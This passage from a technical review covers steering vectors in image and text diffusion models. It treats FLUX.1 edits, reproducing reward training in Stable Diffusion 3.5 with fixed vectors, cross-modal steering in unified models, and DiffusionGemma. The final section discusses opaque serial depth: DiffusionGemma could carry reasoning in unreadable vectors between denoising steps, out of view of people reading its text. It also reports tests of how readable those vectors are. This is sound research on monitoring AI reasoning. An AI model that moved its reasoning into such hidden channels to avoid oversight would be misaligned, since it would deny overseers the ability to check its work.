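None of these experiments tests the same edits in both a U-Net's bottleneck and FLUX.1, so the comparison is indirect. The results suggest that the main effect of leaving out the bottleneck is to change where edits are made. Researchers can add glasses, suppress a character or curl someone's hair in FLUX.1, and vectors fitted at one step often work at others, as Asyrp's average vector did in h-space. GeoNaviDiff follows curved paths in a U-Net's bottleneck, so such paths are not unique to transformers.

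The best place to edit depends on the stream, the block and the step, so finding it takes more work. Edits to text tokens work best in the early blocks and the first steps. For image tokens, FluxSpace edits attention-layer outputs throughout the network, the channel transplants worked best in the middle layers, and KANSteer starts at block 18. Local edits are also less reliable without a mask, which FluxSpace and the channel transplants both use. SHIFT has no mask, and it disturbed the surroundings when it removed small objects.

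The bottleneck also gave researchers one compact space to search without naming an attribute first. Haas and colleagues found controls for eyes and eyebrows this way. FluxSpace, SHIFT and KANSteer start from a description of the change, so they can't find controls that nobody has described. Researchers can use ELROND to look for them in FLUX Schnell, but only through changes to a word's embedding.

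## Reproducing reinforcement learning in Stable Diffusion 3.5 with fixed vectors

In the FLUX.1 experiments, researchers looked for vectors that would produce a chosen change, such as glasses or curly hair. Steering vectors can also help explain a change that training has already made. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs, a program or another model gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

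When reinforcement learning changes a weight matrix W by ΔW, the layer's output for a token z changes by ΔWz, which varies with the token and the prompt. A skill such as writing text in images seems to need this flexibility, because every prompt asks for different words. Meral and colleagues asked whether reward training teaches a generator new computation that depends on the input, or mainly shifts it towards what it can already do. To test this, they replaced the weight changes with vectors that are the same for every prompt.

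### Reward training with Flow-GRPO

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a diffusion transformer with separate text and image streams that interact through joint attention. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained this model on three rewards. The text reward falls with each wrong character in the requested words. GenEval checks the number, colours and positions of objects. PickScore is a model trained on people's choices between pairs of images.

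For each prompt, Flow-GRPO generates a group of images and compares their rewards R:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Four images with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get values of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the denoising steps behind the best image more likely and those behind the worst less likely. The usual sampler has no randomness after the starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at each step so the model can try alternatives. A KL penalty keeps the predictions close to those of the original model. Training raised accuracy from 59% to 92% on text rendering and from 63% to 95% on GenEval.

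### Fitting vectors to a tuned model

Meral and colleagues froze the original SD3.5-M and added a vector s to every token of each block's output:

h' = h + a · s(block, stream, pass, half)

The vector depends on the block, the token stream, the pass of classifier-free guidance (with or without the prompt) and the half of the denoising schedule, but is the same for every prompt, token and starting noise. The strength a is 1 in all the main results. With 47 block outputs, two passes, two halves and 1,536 numbers per vector, the whole set has 288,768 numbers. The LoRA adapter that Flow-GRPO trains has 18.8 million.

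They fitted the vectors by velocity matching. They took finished images from the tuned model, added noise to them, and ran both models on the result. The loss is

L(s) = average of ‖v_base+s(xₜ, t, y) − v_tuned(xₜ, t, y)‖²

where v is the predicted velocity, xₜ the noisy image, t the noise level and y the prompt or an empty prompt. Gradient descent changes only s. The reward doesn't appear in the loss, although Meral and colleagues used it on separate prompts to choose how long to train. Choosing by the loss instead would have made little difference.

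A simpler alternative was to run both models on the same noisy images and average the differences between their activations. This is a difference of means between two models instead of between two sets of examples.

### How much of the gain the vectors recover

The table shows what share of the tuned model's reward gain each kind of vector recovered on test prompts. HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 are preference models like PickScore. Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 generate video, and the Wan2.2 model had to solve visual puzzles whose solutions a program could check.

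| Model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, no KL penalty | PickScore | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | Text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1 dev | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1 dev, all weights trained | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 | HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2, all weights trained | Puzzle score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

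The recovered share can exceed 100% because the vectors are fitted to match velocities, and the remaining errors can raise a reward as well as lower it. The Wan2.2 result is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 76% to 106%. Meral and colleagues examined six tuned video models but used only these two because the other four showed no clear gain to recover.

The vectors also succeeded on mostly the same images as the tuned models. The original model failed and the tuned model succeeded on 641 combinations of a GenEval prompt and a starting noise. The vectors succeeded on 91.4% of these, and the tuned model succeeded on 93.3% when run on the same prompts with different noise.

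Averaged vectors did worse than fitted vectors for different reasons on different rewards. For PickScore, they pointed in nearly the right direction but were too short. Scaling them to the length of the fitted vectors increased their gain from 0.95 to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors. For text, the direction was wrong as well. Using only the part of the fitted vectors at right angles to the averaged ones kept 96% of the fitted vectors' gain. An average includes every change in the activations, whether or not it affects the image, whereas velocity matching favours changes that affect the output. AxBench found a similar advantage in language models, where a direction learned by gradient descent steered better than a difference of means.

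However, different vectors can have the same effect. Two fits for text, one starting from zero and the other from the averaged vectors, reached nearly the same gain (0.317 and 0.324), but the cosine similarity between the fitted vectors was only 0.33. A fitted set therefore shows that a constant shift is enough to produce the gain, but it doesn't identify the change that reinforcement learning made.

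### Comparisons with other kinds of change

Meral and colleagues fitted LoRAs with as many parameters as the vectors to seven of the tuned models. They found no clear difference in six cases, and the vectors did much better on Wan2.1 (111.9% against 69.7%). The LoRAs could in principle have done better than the vectors, because a LoRA's effect depends on the input.

They also checked whether fixed vectors can imitate any small change to the weights. They replaced the trained LoRA weights with random ones, scaled to change the velocity by a roughly similar amount, and fitted vectors to the result. The vectors removed 44% and 33% of the loss for the two random changes, compared with 86% for the PickScore model and 69% for the text model. The changes made by reinforcement learning were therefore easier to imitate with fixed vectors than the random changes were.

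The result was different when FLUX.1 was taught a new face from ten pictures with DreamBooth, a form of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples instead of rewards. For six invented people, the vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in likeness, while LoRAs of the same size recovered 81 to 91%. The vectors reproduced a person's general appearance but could give them someone else's face. This supports the idea that a constant shift is better at bringing out existing abilities than at adding new information, though the vectors still recovered most of the gain.

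The original SD3.5-M already had some of the abilities that the rewards improved. It wrote the requested text exactly in 21% of attempts, and the vectors raised this to 60%. Adding "with clear, legible text" to the prompt raised the text reward by only 0.011, compared with about 0.32 for the vectors. In AxBench, by contrast, prompting a language model worked better than steering it.

### Training the vectors with the reward

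Fitted vectors copy a solution that reinforcement learning has already found. To test whether reinforcement learning could find such vectors directly, Meral and colleagues ran Flow-GRPO on the frozen SD3.5-M, training only the vectors, starting from zero. The trained vectors reached 104.6% of the tuned model's gain on text and 103.6% on PickScore. The fitted vectors therefore probably fell short because of the fitting method, not because of a limit on what constant vectors can do. These results don't show that vectors have a higher limit than weights, because the published models used for comparison might have improved with longer training.

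Twenty-five people also compared images for 50 prompts. They preferred images made with the reward-trained vectors to those from the original model 62% of the time for PickScore and 65% for text (counting ties as half). They preferred them to images from the tuned models 52% of the time for both, which is not a clear preference.

### How a constant vector affects each prompt differently

The vectors contain no information about the requested words, so the frozen model must supply it. To find out how the vectors take effect, Meral and colleagues fitted them to only part of the model. A set of just 35,328 numbers, applied to the text stream alone and only in the pass with the prompt, during the first half of the schedule, recovered 89.5% of the gain on text and 73.7% of the gain on PickScore. SHIFT also had its strongest effect on FLUX.1's text tokens in the first steps.

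The model computes the velocity from the image stream, so a change to the text tokens can affect the image only through joint attention. In the replacement test, image tokens attended to the text keys and values of the original, unsteered model, while everything else stayed the same. The table shows how much of the gain remained.

| Replaced connection | Steered, text | Tuned, text | Steered, PickScore | Tuned, PickScore |
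|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens reading text | 20.5% | 26.4% | 10.5% | 24.5% |
| Text tokens reading text | 93.6% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 40.9% |

Most of the gain disappeared in both the steered and the tuned models when image tokens could not receive information from the changed text tokens. Replacing the information that text tokens received from the image left at least 84% of the gain in every case. PickScore also depended on information passing between text tokens, perhaps because a general improvement in style has to spread through the whole prompt before it reaches the image.

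In another replacement, Meral and colleagues gave the text-tuned model's image tokens the text keys and values from the original model, with the text vectors added. The tuned model kept 95.2% of its gain with these vectors and 44.0% with the PickScore vectors. The text vectors therefore reproduce most of what the tuned model's image tokens need from the text stream.

The equations for attention show how the same shift can affect image tokens differently. Let m be the share of an image token's attention that goes to text, and q its query. If every text key shifts by δₖ and every text value by δᵥ, the new share m' satisfies

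m' / (1 − m') = m / (1 − m) · exp(q · δₖ / √d)

and the attention output changes by

(m' − m) · (T − I) + m' · δᵥ

Here d is the dimension of the query, and T and I are the attention-weighted averages of the text values and the image values. Suppose an image token gives 20% of its attention to text, so m / (1 − m) = 0.25. If q · δₖ / √d is 1.39, its exponential is about 4, which raises the ratio to 1 and the text share to 50%. If the token's query is at right angles to δₖ, the share stays at 20%. A token on a sign could therefore take in more of the requested words, which are already in T, while a token in the sky hardly changes. These equations are a simplification, because normalisation in SD3.5-M makes the shift vary somewhat between text tokens.

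The effect on the keys depends on joint attention. In ordinary cross-attention, image tokens attend only to text tokens, so adding the same vector to every key multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the softmax cancels. In Wan2.1, which uses cross-attention, adding a constant to the input of the keys alone recovered none of the gain, while adding one to the input of both keys and values recovered about 108%. Joint attention therefore gives a constant vector another way to affect the image, but constant vectors can also work without it.

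### Similar results in language models

Researchers had already used rewards to train steering vectors in language models. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer to solve mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the vectors raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.6% to 73.8%, while training all the weights raised it to 78.9%. Much of the gain may come from answer format, because the reward required a particular one. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured 51.9% for the same model without the vectors on the same kind of problem, though with different prompts and grading.

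Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, trained vectors without correct answers by rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. Training about 100,000 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 problems from 45.9% to 76.7%, close to the 77.0% reached by training all its weights. On 4,500 problems not used in training, the vectors raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9%.

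A fixed vector can take effect by a different route than in SD3.5-M. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mainly made the answer begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain. A vector one layer earlier worked mostly through the MLP and left the attention pattern almost unchanged.

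Venhoff and colleagues used vectors for separate reasoning behaviours, such as checking a result, and used the tuned model to determine when to add each one. This recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gain from supervised training on another model's reasoning. The result supports the same distinction as the DreamBooth experiment, although the intervention isn't constant. In two of the models, choosing the behaviours at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28%.

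In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made very small changes to the weights instead. Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on school mathematics, while supervised training reached 83%. They suggest that a reward carries few bits of information, nearly all of them relevant, whereas a written solution also contains many irrelevant details. The effect of a small weight change still depends on the input, so their result concerns the size of the change, not whether its effect can be constant.

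### Reward and image quality

On new noisy images, the fitted vectors closed 88% of the squared difference in velocity for the PickScore model and 69% for the text model, so they don't reproduce everything that reinforcement learning changed. Meral and colleagues don't claim that the tuned models use such vectors internally. All eight models learned through policy gradients, the family of methods that includes Flow-GRPO, so the result may not hold for other kinds of reward training.

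A higher reward does not always mean a better picture. Without the KL penalty, Flow-GRPO still reached 95% on GenEval, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 when the penalty was used. PickScore training reduced the variety of images for the same prompt to 51.7% of the original, and the fitted vectors reduced it to 52.2%. The vectors also matched the tuned model's loss of colour variation almost exactly, so they reproduce side effects of the training as well as the reward.

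In *NormGuard*, Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found another side effect in SD3.5-M. Three methods of reward training increased the length of the predicted velocity by 5 to 15%, and the images had unnatural lighting and overly sharp edges. Scaling the velocity back during generation left the reward almost unchanged but didn't repair the images. Penalising excess length during training worked better.

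The lost variety may be recoverable. *ReNFT* (2026) reports that images that reward training made rare remain accessible inside the generator. Its repair method increased a measure of diversity by 55 to 59% while keeping about 99% of the reward.

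## Steering text and images with one vector in unified multimodal models

In the experiments described so far, researchers added each steering vector to the same kind of activation they had computed it from. Some models process words and pictures in a single residual stream, so a researcher can compute a vector for happiness from sentences, add it to the tokens of an image and see whether the person in the image smiles. If so, the model's representations of happiness in text and in images have something in common.

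### Ways to join text and images

CLIP has separate encoders for images and text, which its developers trained together on pictures with captions. It doesn't generate anything.

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text but outputs only text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into vectors, an adapter converts these to a form the language model can use, and the language model processes them in the same sequence as the words.

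A unified multimodal model generates both text and images. In the simplest version, a tokenizer turns each image into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and one transformer predicts the next token, whether text or image, using the same weights. A decoder then turns the image tokens into pixels. Some models that people call unified share much less. BAGEL, according to *UniSpace* (2026), uses one set of image features for understanding and another for generation, and the two pathways interact through shared self-attention.

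### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in different forms. One responds to a photograph of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. This neuron is in the image encoder, which receives the word as a picture, so it doesn't show that CLIP's image and text encoders share neurons or directions. This link between writing and images also meant that a written label on an object could make CLIP misclassify the object.

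*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports similar neurons in a language model trained only on text and then given image features as input. Changing the activity of these neurons removed concepts from the model's captions.

### Text vectors in vision-language models

Most vision-language models are built from a trained language model, so vectors from the language model may still work in the vision-language model. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took a sparse autoencoder direction for "red" from Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model. They added it to the image tokens of PaliGemma 2 10B, a vision-language model built on Gemma, as it processed a plain yellow-orange image. As they increased the strength, the model's answer changed to orange and then to red.

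They then tried to improve answers about where objects are in relation to each other. The vector was the difference between the mean representation of words that express spatial relations and that of other words in the same sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Unsteered | Best prompt | Vector on text tokens | Vector on image tokens | Vector on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
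| PaliGemma 2 3B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 79.3 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3 8B | 73.3 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

Steering beat prompting here, the reverse of AxBench's result for text. But most of the gain came from adding the vector to text tokens. Adding it to image tokens alone changed scores by −0.7 to +3.3 points. The scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 150, so the largest gain, 7.3 points, is probably 11 questions.

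### Cross-modal steering in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested whether a vector from text changes the images a model generates, and whether a vector from images changes its writing in the same way. Vision-language models can't be used to test either effect, so the study used three unified models: UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion).

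The dataset covers eight concepts, each with two opposite poles, and has 100 minimal pairs per concept in each modality. A text pair is two sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". An image pair is made by generating a picture and having an image-editing model change it towards each pole while keeping everything else the same. The activation is taken from the last token for text and averaged over all the picture's tokens for images. The vector is the average difference in activation within pairs, as in contrastive activation addition.

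They scaled the vector to length 1 and added it to every generated token at four neighbouring layers, or eight in Emu3.5, which has more layers. For text, they also added it to the words in the prompt that named the subject. They tested it on neutral prompts, such as a request to describe a day in the city and mention a parked car.

Another language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged the results. It compared a steered output with an unsteered one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that showed more of a given pole. A choice that matched the steering scored 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scored 0. Averaging over 20 prompts and all steering strengths gives the area under the curve, or AUC. Zeng and colleagues then divided the AUC of the transferred vector by that of the vector from the same modality:

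recovery on images = AUC(text vector on images) / AUC(image vector on images)

recovery on text = AUC(image vector on text) / AUC(text vector on text)

A recovery of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as the ordinary one. The judge's assessments agreed moderately well with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The measure uses a separate range of strengths for each kind of vector, ending just past the point where outputs broke down. For images in Liquid, the range went up to 0.5 for image vectors and 1.5 for text vectors. A transferred vector can therefore reach a recovery of 1 even if it needs a much higher strength.

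### Which concepts transfer

These are the results for UniAR's middle layers. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the text vector and the image vector.

| Concept | Recovery on images | Recovery on text | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (sad, happy) | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Age (young, old) | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Cleanness (clean, dirty) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Chaos (peaceful, chaotic) | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
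| Size (small, large) | 0.73 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Depth (far, near) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Position (left, right) | 0.07 | none | −0.02 |
| Colour (blue, red) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.74 | |

Transferred vectors recovered an average of 84% of the effect on images and 74% of the effect on text. The text average excludes position because even the text vector for position barely affected text, which left too little effect to compare with. Without position, the image average would be about 95%.

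Across all three models and three ranges of layers, emotion transferred most evenly, with an average recovery of 0.95 in both directions. Size transferred well to images (1.12) but poorly to text (0.32). Position failed to transfer, with recoveries of 0.08 on images and 0.01 on text. The method may be partly responsible, because adding the same vector to every image token doesn't specify which side of the picture to use. However, UniAR's own image vector moved objects to some extent, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

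In Emu3.5 and Liquid, text vectors often steered images better than image vectors did, with average recoveries of 1.10 and 1.20. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the image vectors in these models are weak. In the middle layers, image vectors reached an AUC on images of 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A high recovery can therefore come with a small effect. In the middle layers, Emu3.5's recovery of 1.23 corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.54, while UniAR's recovery of 0.84 corresponds to roughly 0.70.

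Image vectors had less effect on text in Emu3.5 and Liquid, recovering 59% and 39% respectively in the middle layers. In late layers, recovery rose to 87% and 91%. Steering also reduced the text's fluency in all three models, to about three-quarters of its normal level at the strength where the concept showed most.

### Formality and resolution

Some concepts, such as formality, belong mainly to one modality. Zeng and colleagues computed a formality vector in UniAR from sentence pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", then added it to image tokens. Steering towards formality put people in suits, arranged laundry in neat stacks and made a menu plain and typeset. Steering the other way made scenes warmer and more cluttered. The sentence pairs didn't mention clothes or furniture, so the vector may also represent the settings in which people write formally, such as offices.

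A vector derived from English and French sentences gave houses mansard roofs and filled posters with invented French-looking words. It also made people look more feminine, a side effect that the sentences don't explain. Scenes that the prompt placed in East Asia stayed East Asian at every steering strength.

Comparing images with copies reduced to 48 × 48 pixels produced a low-resolution vector that could also be tested on text. Adding it during text generation shortened one description from 65 words to 36, and the model wrote of a "blurry" view and of not being sure what it was doing. With random vectors of the same size, descriptions were 57 to 73 words long, so the shortening wasn't a general effect of steering.

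A camera-height vector controlled images cleanly but had little effect on text. When the model completed "The shot was taken from", steering towards a low camera raised the probability of "below" from 3.7% to 12.8%, but "below" still wasn't the top choice. The evidence for all these concepts is mostly selected examples from one model.

### Separate regions with similar directions

Other experiments suggest that models represent text and images separately. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared text and image activations in the residual stream. In Chameleon, a unified model trained on both from the start, the two were almost at right angles at every layer, with a median cosine similarity below 0.10. In Emu3, the predecessor of Emu3.5, the similarity fell from 0.2 in the first layers to about 0 in the last. In LLaVA, a vision-language model built on a pretrained language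 model, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5.

Steering vectors can transfer despite this separation because they are differences. Suppose activations have three dimensions, with the first large for text, the second large for images and the third for happiness:

- Happy sentence (10, 0, 1), sad sentence (10, 0, −1)
- Happy image (0, 10, 1), sad image (0, 10, −1)

The happy sentence and the happy image have a cosine similarity of only 0.01, and the happy image is seven times farther from the happy sentence than from the sad image. But subtracting the sad vector from the happy one gives (0, 0, 2) in both modalities, because the components that distinguish text from images cancel out.

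UniAR fits this pattern less closely. Its average happy image is 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence, but its text and image vectors for emotion have a cosine similarity of 0.47, far above that of random vectors.

Shared directions don't explain every transfer, however. In UniAR, cosine similarity predicted recovery fairly well on images (a rank correlation of 0.76) but not on text (0.17). The two depth vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, yet each worked in the other modality. At its maximum strength of 15, the text vector moves an image token only 0.45 (15 × 0.03) along the image vector, which is itself used at strengths up to 10. The later layers must therefore turn two different changes into similar results. Meral and colleagues' two sets of vectors for text rendering also had similar effects despite pointing in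 different directions.

Serra and colleagues also found that in Chameleon and Emu3, most information about an image reaches the text through a single token placed after the image. Blocking attention to this token greatly reduced the quality of captions. Cross-modal steering doesn't depend on this route, because it adds the image vector directly to the text tokens.

### Knowledge edits and circuits

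Editing a unified model to change what it writes often doesn't change the images it generates. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used successors of ROME to edit the weights of three unified models, for example to make a model state that apples are blue. They then asked for a picture of an apple without mentioning its colour. Across 2,971 subjects, edits succeeded in text up to about 92% of the time. The highest overall success rate in images was 18.5%, from a model and editing method that succeeded in text 76% of the time. The text test was fairly lenient because it checked only the first token of the answer, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

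Accuracy rose by up to 18.6 points when the edited model wrote out the relevant fact before generating the picture. The new fact was therefore available to the model but did not reliably reach the image. Gao and colleagues trace the problem to the path between the text representations and the image generator. In some designs a projection layer weakens the edit, and in others the edit reaches the generator but is too weak to override the usual red apple. Adding a steering vector to the image tokens avoids that path, and researchers can adjust the vector's strength.

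Nikankin and colleagues looked for the components that vision-language models use for the same task in text and in images, such as counting the bananas in a list or in a picture. On average, only 18% of the components were the same. But swapping the components that process the question or produce the answer between the two versions hardly changed performance, while swapping those that process the list or the picture reduced it. Different attention heads and neurons can thus perform equivalent functions, perhaps by adding similar vectors to the residual stream, so low overlap between components doesn't rule out directions shared by text and images.

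In the closest earlier study of cross-modal steering, Wang and Li (2026) found, according to Zeng and colleagues, that text vectors transferred well to images but image vectors had little effect on text. Wang and Li worked mainly with BAGEL, which has separate weights for text and image generation, and they measured answers to closed questions instead of free writing. They also computed both kinds of vector from text inputs, whereas Zeng and colleagues used pairs of pictures. Any of these differences could explain the weaker transfer. The two studies' results also overlap, since Emu3.5 and Liquid showed the same asymmetry outside their late layers.

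Training may favour the same direction. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that learning language and image understanding helps a model generate images, while learning to generate images helps the other abilities very little.

### Tokenizers trained on meaning or on pixels

UniAR's image tokens come from a vision encoder trained to match language, so pictures of two different dogs can receive similar tokens. Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokenizers trained to reconstruct pixels. These tokenizers give each patch the code that best redraws it, so a red patch may receive the same code whether it belongs to a car or an apple. Zeng and colleagues think this difference may be why UniAR transfers best.

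Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, tested a related idea with invented objects and made-up names such as "brindolt". They recorded a model's average activation while it processed pictures of the object. Then they rotated the activation for the name towards this average at one layer, without changing any weights, and prompted the model to draw the object. As a control, they rotated it towards the activation for a real word, such as "elephant". The table gives the share of images in which another network recognised the intended object.

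| Model | Image features trained on | Unedited | Target from pictures | Target from a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | Meaning | 0.036 | 0.584 | not reported |
| Janus-Pro | Meaning | 0.052 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | Pixels | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.656 |
| Omni-Diffusion | Pixels | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

The word target changed what the two pixel-based models drew, so the edit itself worked and only the target from pictures failed. In BAGEL, the edit worked best at layer 7 of 28 and had no effect from layer 14 onwards.

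Sharing more weights was not enough to improve transfer. Image understanding and image generation share 50% of their weights in BAGEL and 87% in Janus-Pro, but what BAGEL learned in one task carried over better to the other. Kang and colleagues (2026) found consistent transfer in models with a fully shared transformer and a single visual encoder, and little or none in loosely connected designs. Shared weights may therefore help, but only if the image features are also suitable.

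Qiu and colleagues and the study of Emu3.5 and Liquid both found that, in pixel-based models, directions from text could control images, while directions from images were weaker or useless. But image vectors steered text in the late layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, so a pixel-based tokenizer doesn't prevent transfer altogether. Averaging over 100 pairs may recover a broad attribute such as happiness from features that can't identify a particular object. The models within each study also differ in size, training data and architecture, so neither study isolates the effect of the tokenizer.

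## Reading DiffusionGemma, a language model that writes by denoising

Most language models write one token at a time and can't change earlier tokens. A text diffusion model starts with a block of noise and revises all its tokens together over several steps, much as an image diffusion model turns noise into a picture. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, also passes a vector for every position from each denoising step to the next. Part of its reasoning could therefore take place in vectors that never appear as text. Researchers have tested how much of the information in these vectors they can read, and have used sparse autoencoders to steer two simpler text diffusion models.

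### How DiffusionGemma generates text

Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes two kinds of noise for text. Masked diffusion, which LLaDA and Dream use, replaces tokens with a mask symbol. The model then fills in the masked tokens, which normally stay fixed afterward. DiffusionGemma instead uses uniform noise, which replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Any token may be wrong, so the model can revise all of them at every step.

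DiffusionGemma works on a canvas of 256 tokens. For longer texts, it finishes one canvas, appends it to the prompt and starts another. The prompt and finished canvases use ordinary left-to-right attention, but within the current canvas every token can attend to every other, including later ones.

According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), each denoising step has four parts:

1. The model computes a probability for each of about 262,000 vocabulary tokens at every position.
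2. The sampler draws a token for each position. It keeps the ones the model is most certain about and replaces the rest with new random tokens.
3. For each position, the model adds up the embeddings (input vectors) of all vocabulary tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
4. The new canvas and these vectors go into the next step, where a small network transforms the vectors before the model adds them to the canvas tokens' own embeddings.

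The vector from the third part is the self-conditioning vector:

s = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Here e is a token's embedding and p is its probability. Suppose "Paris" has the embedding (2, 0) and "Rome" has (0, 2). If the model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the vector is (1.5, 0.5). The canvas may contain only "Paris" at this position, but the vector also reflects the probability of "Rome".

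The sampler measures certainty by entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. It considers positions in order of increasing entropy and accepts each one as long as the entropies of those already accepted add up to at most 0.1. With entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.5, it accepts the first three. Generation stops when the average entropy is very low and two successive steps predict the same text, or after 48 steps. It takes about 12 steps on average.

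Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, an ordinary language model, first on noisy text and then with reinforcement learning. DiffusionGemma generates about 1,500 tokens per second on one graphics processor, compared with 204 for Gemma 4, or 303 when Gemma 4 uses a standard speed-up method. DiffusionGemma is less accurate than Gemma 4, scoring 73.2% against 82.3% on a test of graduate-level science and 69.1% against 88.3% on competition mathematics.

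### Opaque serial depth

An ordinary language model reduces the result of each pass to a single token. If a problem needs more sequential steps than one pass can provide, the model has to write some of them down, where people can read them. DiffusionGemma may run 48 passes before it finishes a canvas, with 256 vectors going from each pass to the next. It could compare several answers or switch from one to another without leaving any trace in the final text.

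*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure this possibility. It describes a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and marks the values that people can read. Opaque serial depth is the largest number of consecutive operations between one readable value and the next. Because many circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size.

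Operations that can run side by side don't add depth. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at once and then their sums. In one of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' examples, a network has one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple nonlinear function, for a depth of 2.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
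- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. In an ordinary language model, every written token counts as readable, so the opaque depth is the depth of one pass, however long the model reasons. If the model fed back unreadable vectors instead of tokens, the opaque depth would grow with every step.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, used a program to compute upper bounds for both models:

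| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the passed vectors | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row assumes all 48 steps, but generation usually stops after 12 to 16, so the typical depth is about a third of the listed value, or roughly ten times Gemma 4's. All three totals are somewhat too high because the program also counts a sorting operation that only makes the computation more efficient. The passed vectors determine whether DiffusionGemma is about as opaque as Gemma 4 or many times more so.

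### Reading the passed vectors

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the information in these vectors the model needs. At every step and position, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. They computed the vector from these altered probabilities, so it no longer contained information about the relative probabilities of the other tokens.

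Keeping only the top 8 tokens was enough to match the unmodified model on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% was also enough. At most 33 tokens per position can meet that threshold, and often far fewer do. The tokens kept their exact probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that a list of tokens without weights would be enough. The results are also averages, so the restricted model may still do worse on some problems.

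A short list of tokens is useful to a reader only if the tokens make sense. To check this, Engels and colleagues generated responses to 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations and compared the leading tokens at each step with the final text. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token at the same position or within ten positions on either side, or if it was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of those final tokens.

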